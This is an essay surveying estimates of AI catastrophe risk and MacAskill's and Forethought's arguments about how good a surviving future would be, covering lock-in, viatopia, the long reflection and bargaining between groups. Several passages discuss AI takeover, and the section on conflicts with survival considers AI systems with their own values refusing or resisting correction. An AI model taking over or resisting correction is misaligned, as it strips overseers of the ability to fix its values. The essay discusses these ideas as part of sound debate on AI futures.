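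The conditions are also not sufficient. Plan A includes an agreement, years of extra time and institutions that act on warnings, and Lifland still gives it a 28% risk of takeover. Adding alignment that works would remove most of this risk, but a small group could use aligned AI to take power. Parikh's criteria for a good plan, in *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion*, include avoiding nuclear war, avoiding seizures of power by states, and thinking carefully before making irreversible decisions, which is more about having a good future than about surviving.

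The conditions also depend heavily on one another, so multiplying their separate chances would mislead, as it does with Carlsmith's premises. Suppose an international agreement has a 20% chance of happening, and the chance of having enough time is 80% with an agreement and 10% without one. Suppose also that alignment has a 70% chance of succeeding with enough time and a 25% chance without it. The chance of getting all three is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 11.2%. The overall chance that alignment succeeds is 35.8%, because it can succeed without an agreement or enough time.

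A single condition for avoiding catastrophe can require many things to go right. For an agreement that others can check, *AI 2040* needs the US to propose a deal, China to accept it, companies to reveal their chips, and the checking devices to work. China also builds data centers in Canada, and the US builds them in Mongolia, where the rival country could help seize them, so that whoever breaks the deal loses computing power. One critic quoted by Mowshowitz couldn't imagine Canadian voters agreeing to this. If an agreement had eight such parts, each with an independent 85% chance of working, all eight would work only 27% of the time. At 95% each, that would rise to 66%.

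When Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organization Apollo Research, first read the plan, it seemed to him to need too many unlikely things to go right. He then decided that the problem itself was hard and that this was the best plan anyone had. Greenblatt adds that the plan should hold up fairly well if governments carry out only part of it, since checking chips and publishing research would help a lot on their own. If he is right, multiplying the probabilities of the eight parts gives too pessimistic an estimate, because many of them improve the odds without being essential.

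*Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) is written as a story partly to make such steps visible. It suggests that most proposals for AI policy look worse once somebody tries to describe in detail how they would succeed, and notes that nobody has publicly worked out a rival plan in nearly as much depth. A plan that lists three conditions may therefore look more likely to succeed than one that lists thirty only because nobody has written down the rest of its conditions.

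## How good a future that avoids catastrophe would be

Someone with a p(doom) of 20% gives an 80% chance to all other futures, good and bad. Humanity might avoid catastrophe and still live with poverty, dictatorship or cruelty for a very long time. The philosopher William MacAskill argues that even if we survive, we will probably get a future less than a tenth as good as it could have been. On his numbers, perfecting the futures in which we survive would gain 36 times as much as removing all risk of catastrophe. His argument depends on a demanding standard, by which a world most people would call a utopia might achieve only a tiny fraction of what was possible.

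### Surviving and Flourishing

Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), the first essay in a series MacAskill wrote for that research group, treats the expected value of the future as the product of two factors:

value = Surviving × Flourishing

Surviving is the probability that we get through this century without a catastrophe that leaves the future nearly worthless. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if we do, on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best future we could realistically achieve is 1. Because Flourishing is an average rather than a probability, 10% could mean that every surviving future is a tenth as good as the best one, or that one in ten is as good as the best one and the rest are worth almost nothing.

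MacAskill illustrates the model with 80% for Surviving and 10% for Flourishing, which he says are close to his own views:

| Change | Surviving | Flourishing | Value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 10% | 0.08 | |
| Remove all risk of catastrophe | 100% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Make surviving futures as good as possible | 80% | 100% | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Make surviving futures slightly better | 80% | 12.5% | 0.10 | 0.02 |

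The gain in the third row is 36 times the gain in the second. Raising Flourishing by 2.5 percentage points does as much good as eliminating the risk of catastrophe.

For other estimates, we can get the ratio by dividing the odds of Surviving by the "odds" of Flourishing. In MacAskill's example this is 4 divided by 1/9, or 36. The two problems are equally large when Surviving and Flourishing are equal. The table shows how many times more there is to gain from perfecting surviving futures than from removing the risk:

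| p(doom) | If Flourishing is 10% | If it is 50% | If it is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, the median AI researcher in 2023 | 171 | 19 | 2.1 |
| 20%, MacAskill's example | 36 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 61%, implied by the *AI 2040* estimates | 5.8 | 0.6 | 0.07 |
| 90%, near Nate Soares's view | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

MacAskill accepts that his argument fails for people with a very high p(doom). In a comment on MacAskill (2025), *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, Seth Herd argued that nobody who looks closely at alignment can defend a risk below 10%, so the chance of survival is far from its maximum. Another commenter, Ben West, replied that the argument only requires Surviving to be well above Flourishing, so if Flourishing is 10%, the argument can hold even with a substantial risk of doom.

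These comparisons assume that "doom" means what MacAskill means by not surviving. In *Supplement*, MacAskill (2026) counts a future as nearly worthless if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. If AI systems took over and produced a future worth 1% of the best one, that would count as survival with very low Flourishing, but it would be an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's broad definition. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* similarly objected that most permanent changes with predictably bad long-term effects would leave us with less than 10% of the value we could otherwise have had, and so would count as existential catastrophes. This is partly a dispute about labels, since the loss is the same size whichever factor it falls under. But it matters to anyone who subtracts a p(doom) from 100%, because the narrower the definition of doom, the worse the remaining futures can be.

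Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that an exclusive focus on existential risk makes sense if likely futures are either extremely good or close to worthless. Avoiding a near-worthless future would then mean getting an extremely good one, so the probability of survival would be all we needed to know.

The two factors may also be connected. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and Flourishing at 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and Flourishing at 1%. The average risk is still 20% and average Flourishing is still 10%. But 95% of catastrophes happen in the badly run world, so the future saved by preventing one has an average Flourishing of only 1.9%, about a fifth of the 10% that the simple model implies.

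The commenter Larks doubted that dangerous worlds are also worse in other ways. Competition between companies and countries makes AI more dangerous, but it has also produced much of human progress, and a world under a single all-powerful government might be both safer and worse. MacAskill agreed about the past but thought it unclear whether competition would do as much good after AGI, when societies would no longer differ much in how fast they make discoveries. Neither has much evidence, so the fivefold discount is best treated as an illustration.

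### Why the best futures may be a narrow target

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse defend the low figure for Flourishing in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025). They call a future near-best, or a eutopia, if it has at least 90% of the value of the best feasible one, and mostly great if it has at least 50%. They argue that very few futures would reach even 50% unless people deliberately tried to find out what was best and bring it about.

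They start with past moral errors. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or brutal punishments, and often even the victims didn't see these as wrong. Today we raise tens of billions of animals a year in miserable conditions. Greater wealth did not automatically correct these errors, so they see no reason to expect it to correct the next ones.

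Their test case is a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't hurt others. War is over, nature has recovered and hardly any animal suffers. They look for single mistakes that could deprive such a world of most of its potential value, even if nobody living in it noticed.

Digital minds could come to vastly outnumber people. If the law treats them as property, their lives might be far worse than they could have been. If they get full rights, including the vote, they would soon be a large majority and control most of society. On moral views that give special importance to human values, this outcome could mean losing nearly everything worthwhile.

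The first period of space settlement may determine who owns almost all the resources that humanity will ever be able to reach. If whoever arrives first can keep what they find, a handful of people could end up with most of these resources. An equal division would avoid this, but many shares might go to people who waste them or use them to do harm. Leaving other star systems untouched would satisfy some environmentalists, but anyone who thinks a planet full of happy lives is better than bare rock would see it as an enormous waste.

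The paper argues that there is often no safe option that most reasonable moral views would accept, so future people will have to get many hard questions right. It doesn't say which answers are right.

To show why one mistake could matter so much, they suggest treating the value of the future as a product. Suppose there are five questions, such as how to treat digital minds and how to divide up space, and a future gets a score between 0 and 1 on each:

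| Future | Scores | Average score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers to everything | 0.9 on all five | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| One serious mistake | 0.9 on four, 0.1 on one | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| Middling answers to everything | 0.5 on all five | 0.50 | 0.03 |

The mistake in the second row reduces the future's value by almost 90% if value is the product of the scores, but would reduce it by less than a fifth if value were their average. In the paper's calculation using the product, each score is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average future is then worth about 0.03, three quarters of futures are worth less than about 0.034, and only one in a thousand is worth more than roughly 0.48.

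Like Carlsmith's list of premises, this model is open to the multiple-stage fallacy. It also assumes the scores are independent, though a society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably also divide up space sensibly. If all five scores were always equal, the average future would be worth 0.17 instead of 0.03. In the discussion under MacAskill and Moorhouse's *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), Moorhouse likewise notes that correlation can greatly raise the expected value of the future without improving any single factor.

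*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a 2026 critique, points out that a product of positive scores can never be negative, although a future full of suffering could be worse than extinction. MacAskill takes such futures seriously, but the model assumes that surviving futures are good on average. If they weren't, raising the chance of survival would make things worse.

### Whether more is always better

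A number like 10% needs a precise meaning before anyone can dispute it. MacAskill and Moorhouse define value through gambles. A future is worth 10% if it is exactly as good as a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. So anyone who thinks the common-sense utopia is worth less than 10% should turn down a guarantee of it in favor of that gamble. The authors admit that their own intuitions strongly favor the guarantee. They conclude that these intuitions are mistaken, and much of their case depends on how value grows with resources:

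| How value works | Are near-best futures hard to reach? |
|---|---|
| It grows in proportion to resources, without limit | Yes, because we would have to use nearly everything within reach, in nearly the best way |
| The whole universe has a maximum value | Yes, because our share is so small that value still grows almost in proportion |
| Our contribution has a maximum, and good and bad things count separately | Yes, because a tiny amount of bad is enough to spoil the total |
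| Our contribution has a maximum, and we subtract the bad from the good first | Probably not |

On the view in the first row, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value, because we could eventually affect about 20 billion galaxies. Even filling all of them with happy people might fall far short of that value, because the best uses of resources may be far better than ordinary good ones. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about what future minds could feel, but it suggests that the best experiences can be much better than the rest.

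The third row is more surprising. Suppose one happy solar system takes us halfway to the maximum value from good things, and bad things have an equal and opposite limit. A civilization that uses 10^22 stars well and one star system badly then gets almost all the possible value from good things, but the one bad system subtracts half of that maximum, leaving the total below 50%.

Only the last view makes a wide range of futures nearly as good as the best. The authors object that it lets a trivial change have a vast effect on a future's value. If millions of galaxies of suffering exactly canceled millions of galaxies of happiness, adding one happy solar system would turn a future no better than extinction into a near-best one. The commenter Oscar D proposed a version that avoids this problem by multiplying average well-being by a function of population that levels off as population grows. MacAskill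 agreed that this version avoids the problem, but said it would probably favor near-term extinction, since very bad futures would outweigh very good ones.

These are real problems, but the view that value grows in proportion to resources has serious ones too. It implies that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed utopia in our solar system. Few people would accept that. When every theory has some absurd consequence, it seems reasonable to keep some confidence in the one that best fits ordinary judgment.

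Even a good deal of confidence in limited views of value may not reverse MacAskill's conclusion. In one example, where a perfect future is worth 1, a common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on an unlimited view and 0.8 on each of two limited ones. Someone who finds the three views equally likely could average these values to get 0.53. If there were an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and every future that avoided it were such a utopia, perfecting the future would still gain 3.5 times as much as removing the risk of catastrophe. The authors think this average gives the unlimited view too little weight, because discovering that the universe is a billion times larger would make that view almost irrelevant to choices with fixed stakes.

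### An ordinary standard of flourishing

Most people who hope AI will go well imagine a less cosmic future. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei says that if everything goes right, powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years, defeat most diseases, lift billions of people out of poverty and help liberal democracy spread. He thinks people would still find meaning in relationships and difficult projects, even if AI could do the projects better.

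By this standard, a future flourishes if people are healthy, free and well off. The common-sense utopia passes easily, and so would many less perfect worlds. The following invented example shows how much the choice of standard matters:

| Kind of future | Chance | Value of each | Contribution to total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Survival with widespread poverty or oppression | 30% | 0.01 | 0.003 |
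| Health, plenty and freedom | 46% | 0.08 | 0.037 |
| The best feasible future | 4% | 1 | 0.040 |

The chance of survival is 80%. The chance of flourishing is 50% by the ordinary standard, assuming the best futures also meet it, and 4% by the demanding one. MacAskill's Flourishing factor is 10%, the total value of 0.08 divided by the 80% chance of survival. All four percentages come from the same beliefs. Half of the expected value comes from the outcome in the last row, which has a 4% chance.

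Amodei writes that many attempts to imagine a good world seem to lead to roughly the same place. Such agreement is plausible about curing sick children, but much less so about how to divide up galaxies or how many digital minds to create. He and MacAskill could therefore both be right, about different questions. Amodei doesn't treat even ordinary flourishing as automatic. He says he doesn't know whether his vision is realistic, and he is less confident about its politics than its medicine.

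A low score on the demanding scale can also mislead. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse says that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one may sound barren, but could be wildly better than the world today, and its joy and freedom would be entirely real. A reader asked why we should aim at a target we will probably miss when we could make steady improvements. Moorhouse replied that he hopes both approaches lead to similar actions, such as preventing a few people from taking all the power, but he did not argue that they do. The reader noted that the nearest improvement is sometimes in the opposite direction from the best outcome.

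### How soft the 10% is

The 10% estimate for Flourishing is no better founded than any p(doom), and arguably less so. Forecasters can at least agree on whether humanity has gone extinct, but judging how good a surviving future is requires a theory of value as well as a forecast. MacAskill's range of reasonable estimates runs from 65% for Surviving and 50% for Flourishing to 99% for Surviving and 1% for Flourishing. The resulting ratios range from 1.9 to 9,801, and he settles on something like 100.

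His best defense is that flourishing is the larger problem at every figure in his range, so the conclusion doesn't depend on which one is right. Forethought's essay also treats the uncertainty as a reason to work on better estimates. These points are fair, but his range leaves out the views of those who disagree with him, who expect survival to bring most of the attainable value.

### Whether solved alignment would be enough

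Some of them expect that aligned superintelligence, which would reliably do what people intend, could help us work out what is best and achieve it. Nearly all of the difficulty would then lie in surviving. With a p(doom) of 20%, catastrophe is the larger problem only if Flourishing is above 80%. Suppose survival brings either the best future or one that is 10% as good. To put Flourishing above 80%, someone would have to be at least 78% confident that survival brings the best future.

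MacAskill replies that alignment leaves open what the AI is aligned with. A system that serves its owners will help them get what they want, including things that are bad for everyone else. Forethought adds that people may know the right answer and not care, or may train their AI advisers to give convenient answers, for example that digital minds are mere tools. These replies show that success isn't guaranteed, but it could still be likely, depending on how well people and AI systems would reason about values together and whether those who disagreed could compromise.

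The researcher Carl Shulman raised a related objection in the discussion of the narrow-target argument. If the value of the future depends on getting many things right, fixing one of them still leaves most of the others wrong. Moving from a ten-billionth of the value of the best future to a billionth is a tenfold improvement, but nearly all the possible value is still lost. Much more is at stake in worlds where wiser people, better bargaining and greater wealth would reliably lead to a near-best future. In those worlds, the priority is to prevent a catastrophe or a dictator from interrupting the process.

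MacAskill answered that whether Shulman is right depends on the number of factors. He agreed with Shulman if there are a hundred, but if there are only five, somebody might improve several at once, or correct the last mistake in a society that had avoided the other four. This answer saves the argument by treating the future as less fragile, so it is hard to reconcile with the most extreme estimates of how little value we will get.

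### Whether anyone can improve it

Working on an enormous problem can still be a poor use of effort if nobody can do much about it. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his view. A single laboratory can work on alignment, and a single country can stockpile protective equipment for a pandemic, but rules for digital minds or distant galaxies would probably need international agreement, and many people might oppose them out of self-interest. These questions also arise later, when superintelligent systems may do most of the thinking and today's work may be irrelevant.

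He guesses that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on survival, but also 10 to 100 times more neglected. People badly want to stay alive, so he expects them to spend far more on survival as the danger becomes obvious. Rohin Shah, another commenter, doubted this, because people often fail to act in their own interest when it takes foresight, and they spend more on local sports teams than on research into aging. If Shah is right, work on survival may stay neglected too, and the gap in neglectedness that favors work on flourishing would be smaller.

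MacAskill says that neglectedness and tractability roughly cancel out. With a hundredfold difference in scale, his guesses would make work on flourishing between 10 and 1,000 times as valuable as work on avoiding catastrophe. Yet he concludes only that the two are at least "in the same ballpark". His caution seems wise because all three inputs are rough guesses, but it means the calculation is weaker evidence than its numbers make it appear.

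MacAskill is more persuasive when he compares work on flourishing with AI safety, which he once considered almost hopeless. There was hardly anywhere to work or donate, but years of research and new organizations made progress possible. He suggests starting with small versions of the later problems, such as choosing the values of current AI models or deciding who may mine asteroids, because the answers could set precedents. But AI safety took many years to develop, and MacAskill thinks work on flourishing looks better if AGI is at least three years away. Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, which would leave little time for a new field to grow.

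## Conditions for a flourishing future

William MacAskill used to think that if humanity survived, the future would on average achieve less than 1% of its potential value. He now estimates 5% to 10%, mainly because people might deliberately aim for a near-best future, even if very few futures are that good. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse for Forethought's Better Futures series, describes two ways they could succeed. Either most people come to aim at what is good, or a minority does and trades with everyone else.

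The main lists of conditions for a flourishing future clearly share only three items: a low risk of catastrophe, serious reflection about values, and keeping options open. All three are very broad, and some ways of lowering the risk make it harder to keep options open.

### When most people aim at what is good

The first route requires most people with power to work out what is best and care enough to try to bring it about. They would also have to want whatever is best, even if it isn't their favorite cause. Someone who cares only about fighting poverty would keep fighting it even if she learned that something else did more good.

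MacAskill and Moorhouse think such wide agreement is unlikely. People today agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but these things help with almost any goal. Once everyone has them, a society designed for the most intense pleasure might look nothing like one designed to satisfy people's wishes.

Past moral progress is limited evidence too, since it often happened because the victims of an injustice organized and protested. Chickens can't do that, and companies could design digital minds that never complain. Greater wealth may not help much either. In theory, very rich people run out of selfish things to buy and start spending on others. But the world's billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what their $16 trillion would earn at a 5% return.

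Superintelligent advisers could correct people's factual mistakes, but people might choose advisers who share their assumptions, as politicians do. MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that if moral truths exist regardless of what anyone thinks, they may be so strange that people who learn them won't want to act on them. If no such truths exist, nothing leads people with different starting points to the same view. Even two people who agreed that only pleasure mattered would still have to agree on which of countless possible experiences was best.

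These are good reasons not to expect nearly everyone to agree, but much weaker reasons to doubt that a sizable minority could reach the right view. The paper is more optimistic about that possibility.

### When a minority trades with the rest

Suppose a group with ordinary values controls 90% of every galaxy humanity can reach, and a smaller group controls the other 10%. The majority gets 99% of the value it cares about from the Milky Way and only 1% from the other 20 billion or so galaxies. The minority wants as many happy lives as possible and doesn't mind where they are. This table gives each group's result as a share of the best outcome by its own standards:

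| Arrangement | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 90% | 10% |
| Majority takes the Milky Way, minority takes everything else | 99% | almost 100% |
| Majority takes the Milky Way and half of everything else | 99.5% | 50% |

If the groups swap, both get almost everything they want. But the majority could hold out for half of the other galaxies as well. The minority would still prefer that deal to no deal, even though it would lose half the value it cares about. If the minority has the right view, how good the future is depends heavily on who has more bargaining power.

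Trade helps less when both groups want as many galaxies as possible for different purposes. To gain from trade, they would need a kind of society that suits both, such as one whose people are very happy and very wise. Suppose the best compromise achieves 60% of what each group wants. The majority could agree to build it with a quarter of all resources, use the rest for itself, and still get the 90% it would have had without trade. The minority's result would rise only from 10% to 15%.

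Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes how an agreement can leave everyone much better off than acting alone. Suppose a million people each own a galaxy, and each values a galaxy of their own copies a thousand times as much as a galaxy of flourishing civilizations. Nobody cares about other people's copies. Acting alone, they would all make copies. If they all agree to create flourishing civilizations instead, each gets a million galaxies of something worth a thousandth as much, which is a thousandfold gain.

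If only 500 people owned everything, the same deal would halve the value each of them got, so they would refuse it. This is a strong argument for spreading power widely, because it holds even if people are mostly selfish.

The deal requires a way to make people contribute. Someone who makes copies while the other 999,999 keep their word does about 0.1% better than by joining in, but if everyone does this, the whole gain disappears. Forethought therefore favors distributing power widely, with a government that can tax people to fund shared goals they vote for. The result also depends on what people want. If they devote a fixed share of their wealth to each kind of good, which is one way to describe how people behave today, they won't spend more on shared goods when those goods become cheaper.

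Threats could ruin a future reached through bargaining. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat millions of them unless people who do care hand over their resources. Even a few threats that people carry out could do great harm. If resources used to cause suffering do ten times as much harm as the same resources could do good, using 5% of all resources to carry out threats reduces the value of the future from 100% to 45%. MacAskill and Moorhouse have not studied threats in depth and aren't sure that a legal system could reliably prevent them, which is a serious gap in a route that depends on bargaining.

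### Why some conditions may have to come early

Lock-in means that a state of affairs becomes permanent or nearly so. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), also by MacAskill, defines it somewhat more broadly, to include any event after which we would be much less uncertain about the long-run future. The paper describes several ways lock-in could happen within our lifetimes.

One condition is a constitution that AI enforces. A government could train an AI system to uphold the constitution and make every police and military robot obey it. The government could store copies of the system in many places, and occasionally reload the original to check that later versions still had the same goals. This would be as if the US Supreme Court could ask James Madison what he meant. Two countries could use the same method to make a treaty that neither could break.

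A seizure of power is another threat to a flourishing future. Dictatorships have often weakened when the dictator died, but a future dictator might live indefinitely or run the government with copies of himself. He also might not need to spy on his citizens if he could design new ones to be loyal.

The first claims on space could also last. MacAskill estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to every other galaxy within reach would take only minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output. If a star system is much easier to defend than to capture, whoever gets there first could keep it.

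Rulers wouldn't need to start with a way to hold power forever. They might first secure power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. If each stage carries a 10% risk, the regime has only a 35% chance of lasting ten stages, or about 10,000 years, and will almost certainly fall eventually. If the risk starts at 10% and halves at each stage, the regime has about an 81% chance of lasting forever.

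### Would anything really last?

Many people think the effects of what we do now will probably fade, because very little in history has lasted. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) reviews an earlier book in which MacAskill compared society to molten glass that is easy to shape now but may soon set. The review calls three of his claims contentious: that society is relatively easy to shape today, that people can shape its future values, and that history tends to move from flexibility to rigidity.

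MacAskill answers that past regimes fell because rulers died, technology changed, rivals attacked or leaders made mistakes, and that advanced AI could remove all of these causes. History could be unpredictable and still settle into a lasting state, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably but comes to rest. This argument shows that lock-in is possible, but it is weaker evidence that lock-in is likely, because a regime would have to remove nearly all of those causes at once. Checking an AI system against its original might not be enough either. If a clever but mistaken argument persuades the current system that its constitution requires something new, it could also persuade the original, which reasons in the same way.

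People who raise this objection usually make an exception for extinction, which clearly does last. MacAskill points out that an AI takeover differs from extinction because the AI systems would probably build their own civilization. Anyone who thinks a takeover would make the distant future worse already believes that an event this century could predictably change how good a civilization is, so it is hard for them to rule out that a dictatorship could do the same. Even extinction might matter less than it seems, because another species or aliens might eventually replace us. He suggests that this could reduce the long-term value of preventing extinction by about 75%.

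He expects our uncertainty about the value of the future, measured by its variance, to shrink by only about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. *On the prospects of longtermism* agrees that values could lock in, but argues that concern for the distant future is unlikely to be one of them while people favor themselves and those close to them. If so, preventing permanent arrangements makes more sense than trying to design a good one.

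### Viatopia and the long reflection

MacAskill's proposed goal for the next few decades, "viatopia", fits that advice. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines it as a society that is heading towards a near-best future, even if its members don't yet know what that future would look like. Similarly, people lost in the wilderness may not know where they should end up, but they can still see that climbing to higher ground would help.

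MacAskill contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians design a perfect society and aim for it, although past utopias usually look terrible to later generations. "Protopians", a term from the futurist Kevin Kelly, solve the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks this won't be enough when superintelligence creates many huge problems at once, because people will have to decide whether to speed up and cure diseases sooner or slow down and become wiser first.

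His provisional list for a viatopia starts with things that would help almost any society: material abundance, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe, and the ability to avoid war and to trade. He adds conditions that help a society choose its direction. It should keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, let better arguments win over time, make decisions in ways that help people get what they value, and be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

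Toby Ord has a more specific plan, with three phases that *What is existential security* quotes from his book. Humanity first reaches existential security, where the risk of catastrophe is low and stays low. It then spends a long time working out what is best, which Ord calls the Long Reflection, and only afterwards tries to achieve its potential. In the Future of Life Institute interview *The Precipice* (2020), he compares humanity to an adolescent strong enough to get into serious trouble but not yet wise enough to avoid it. At the time, he advised against trying to slow technology down because other countries would run ahead. Six years later, the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown.

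*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects early statements of the idea by MacAskill, who imagined perhaps 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years. If humanity lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is the same share of its life as seven hours of an 80-year life. The delay would also lose us little because, as *The precipice* notes, the share of galaxies moving beyond our reach each year is quite small.

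Hanson (2021) objects in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* that such a pause would itself be dangerous. Small choices by many people often add up to changes that are impractical to reverse. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take something like a world government, and people might come to see a world of endless discussion as ideal. If ending the pause required broad agreement, a small group could prolong it forever. This is a good objection to any plan that freezes society. Viatopia doesn't require a freeze, but MacAskill's last condition, that nobody can easily overturn its arrangements, is itself a mild form of lock-in.

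Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, makes a different objection, that a world in which careful, thoughtful people control the future has already avoided most of the worst outcomes. The danger is greatest in worlds that never reach this stage, so he sees the prospect of a long reflection as little reason to delay work on those dangers.

Viatopia also has a weakness as a goal. It means a society on track for a near-best future, so it is true by definition that reaching it would put us on track. The useful claim is that the items on MacAskill's list would do so, but he offers the list only as an illustration.

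### Would aligned AI do the rest?

Some people think the list of conditions could be much shorter. A surprising number of those who read drafts of *Convergence and Compromise* thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of producing a near-best future. They believed that, with superintelligent help, he would work out what was good, come to want it, and mostly achieve it. On this view, a flourishing future requires only that people survive and have AI that does what they ask.

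A less extreme version relies on ordinary self-interest. Trade made the world far richer even though few people set out to do that. If everyone had a superintelligent assistant, perhaps people could likewise create an excellent world by pursuing their own happiness. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that self-interested people would have little reason to create additional happy lives or to treat digital servants well. The best experiences might also require a very different kind of mind, and people might not want to change that much.

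In an interview that MichaelA quotes, MacAskill called it reckless to tell obedient AI systems to work out what is right and then do it. He would prefer that they do moral philosophy and present arguments, while people make the decisions at first and hand them over only gradually. This advice is persuasive if a mistake would be permanent, but less so if waiting lets a less patient company or country make the decision instead.

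The shorter list of conditions is quite plausible by an ordinary standard of flourishing. Aligned AI, some sharing of wealth and the absence of a dictator might be enough to give nearly everyone health, plenty and freedom. By MacAskill's standard, one serious moral mistake can eliminate most of the possible value, so very few futures qualify, and people pursuing their own interests would have to reach one by accident.

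The argument about shared goals suggests a position in between. If enough people care even slightly about the same good thing and can coordinate, they might put nearly all their resources into it. The amount of altruism would then matter less than most people assume. But the choice of goal would matter a great deal, since people could also agree on something worthless.

### The case for open competition

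Others would rather let people experiment and compete than choose a path in advance. In standard economic theory, well-functioning markets produce outcomes in which no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. A government might therefore only have to prevent any single company from controlling superintelligence, tax activities that harm others, and leave the rest to buyers and sellers. Charbel Raphael suggests combining viatopia with a budget for solving urgent problems one by one and many small societies that try out different ideas. He notes that shared values usually emerge from history rather than design.

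There is a good case for experimenting with different societies, since nobody knows which is best. MacAskill also accepts that rivalry between countries and ideologies, which a world government might end, has been an important source of change. But the economic result is narrower than it sounds. It holds even if one person owns almost everything, and it doesn't count animals, future people or owned digital minds, because they can't buy anything. It also excludes goods that everyone wants but nobody has a reason to pay for, such as the flourishing civilizations in the example of a million galaxy owners.

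Competition may not favor the truth either. A commenter under the LessWrong post *How to make the future better* worries that a more decentralized and competitive world could more easily derail progress in philosophy. Competition between ideas probably helps reflection, but a race to claim star systems would leave little time for it. Supporters of an open future could welcome the first kind of competition and restrict the second without contradicting themselves.

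### What the lists have in common

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) turns MacAskill's argument into a list of things people could do now. Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* shortens it to six priorities: preventing autocracy, governing the projects that build superintelligence, governing deep space, giving AI good values, deciding on AI rights, and improving AI for reasoning and coordination. The table compares the longer version with the other lists:

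| Condition | *Convergence and Compromise* | *Viatopia* | *How to Make the Future Better* | Long reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk of catastrophe | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Reflection and good reasoning | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Keeping options open | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ways to trade or decide together | yes | yes | yes | in part |
| Widely shared power | yes | no | yes | no |
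| Protection against threats | yes | in part | no | no |
| Rights for digital minds | no | no | yes | no |
| Rules for claiming space | no | no | yes | delay only |

The agreement in the first three rows is less impressive than it looks, because the lists are closer to one school of thought than to four independent opinions. MacAskill wrote or co-wrote three of them and promoted the long reflection together with Ord. Someone starting from economics or human rights might produce quite different rows.

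The shared conditions are also broad, which is the main reason there are only three. Keeping options open, for example, includes preventing dictatorship, delaying claims on space, making new global institutions temporary and slowing AI down. The list is still useful for judging a plan, since a plan that clearly fails one of the conditions needs a very strong justification.

The other conditions are more open to dispute. Spreading power widely makes deals over shared goals possible, but it may also produce the competition that the LessWrong commenter fears. Rights for digital minds are even harder to settle, and MacAskill admits he doesn't know what a good society of humans and digital minds would look like.

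### Conflicts with survival

Central control is the clearest case in which a measure that helps humanity survive could make its future worse. A country or project that is far ahead can slow down at the most dangerous moment without losing its lead, but it might also end up ruling the world. MacAskill therefore prefers versions that divide power, such as several companies within the leading country, a coalition of democracies, or a project that includes every major country.

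We can use his two factors, the chance of surviving and the value of the future if we do, to see how much a loss of freedom might matter. Eli Lifland estimates that the chance of avoiding an AI takeover is 40% if the leading company spends its lead on safety, and 50% if the United States sabotages China's AI program to gain more time. If sabotage also made the future after survival a fifth less valuable on average, for instance by making a single ruler more likely, the loss would cancel out the benefit. Lifland puts the chance at 25% in a race and 72% with a verified slowdown, so a slowdown would have to make that future almost two thirds less valuable to cancel out its benefit. How a plan distributes power therefore matters most when the plan makes us only slightly safer.

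A similar conflict arises over which values AI systems should have. Developers can train a system to accept correction, which protects us if its values turn out to be wrong. But a system that always accepts correction would also serve a dictator. A system with good values of its own might refuse, give its users better moral advice, and treat us well if it ever took over. But it might also resist attempts to fix mistakes in those values. MacAskill wants work on both approaches, and expects companies to prefer predictable systems to ones that are uncertain about morality and try to work out what is best.

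Giving AI systems rights could raise or lower humanity's chance of survival. Granting too many too early could make it easier for AI systems to take control. But a system that can earn money and has some protection from mistreatment has less to gain from a takeover. Having to pay AI systems for their work would also slow development.

MacAskill would like new laws and institutions to expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson argued that every law should lapse after 19 years, since the earth belongs to the living. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, had more recent success with temporary rules. Its members began with interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the US to join, and replaced them with permanent ones about nine years later. Expiry dates seem sensible for rules about claims on space or AI rights,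 where we know very little. They are riskier for a treaty that prevents anyone from building superintelligence, because every country would know when the race might restart and could prepare for it.
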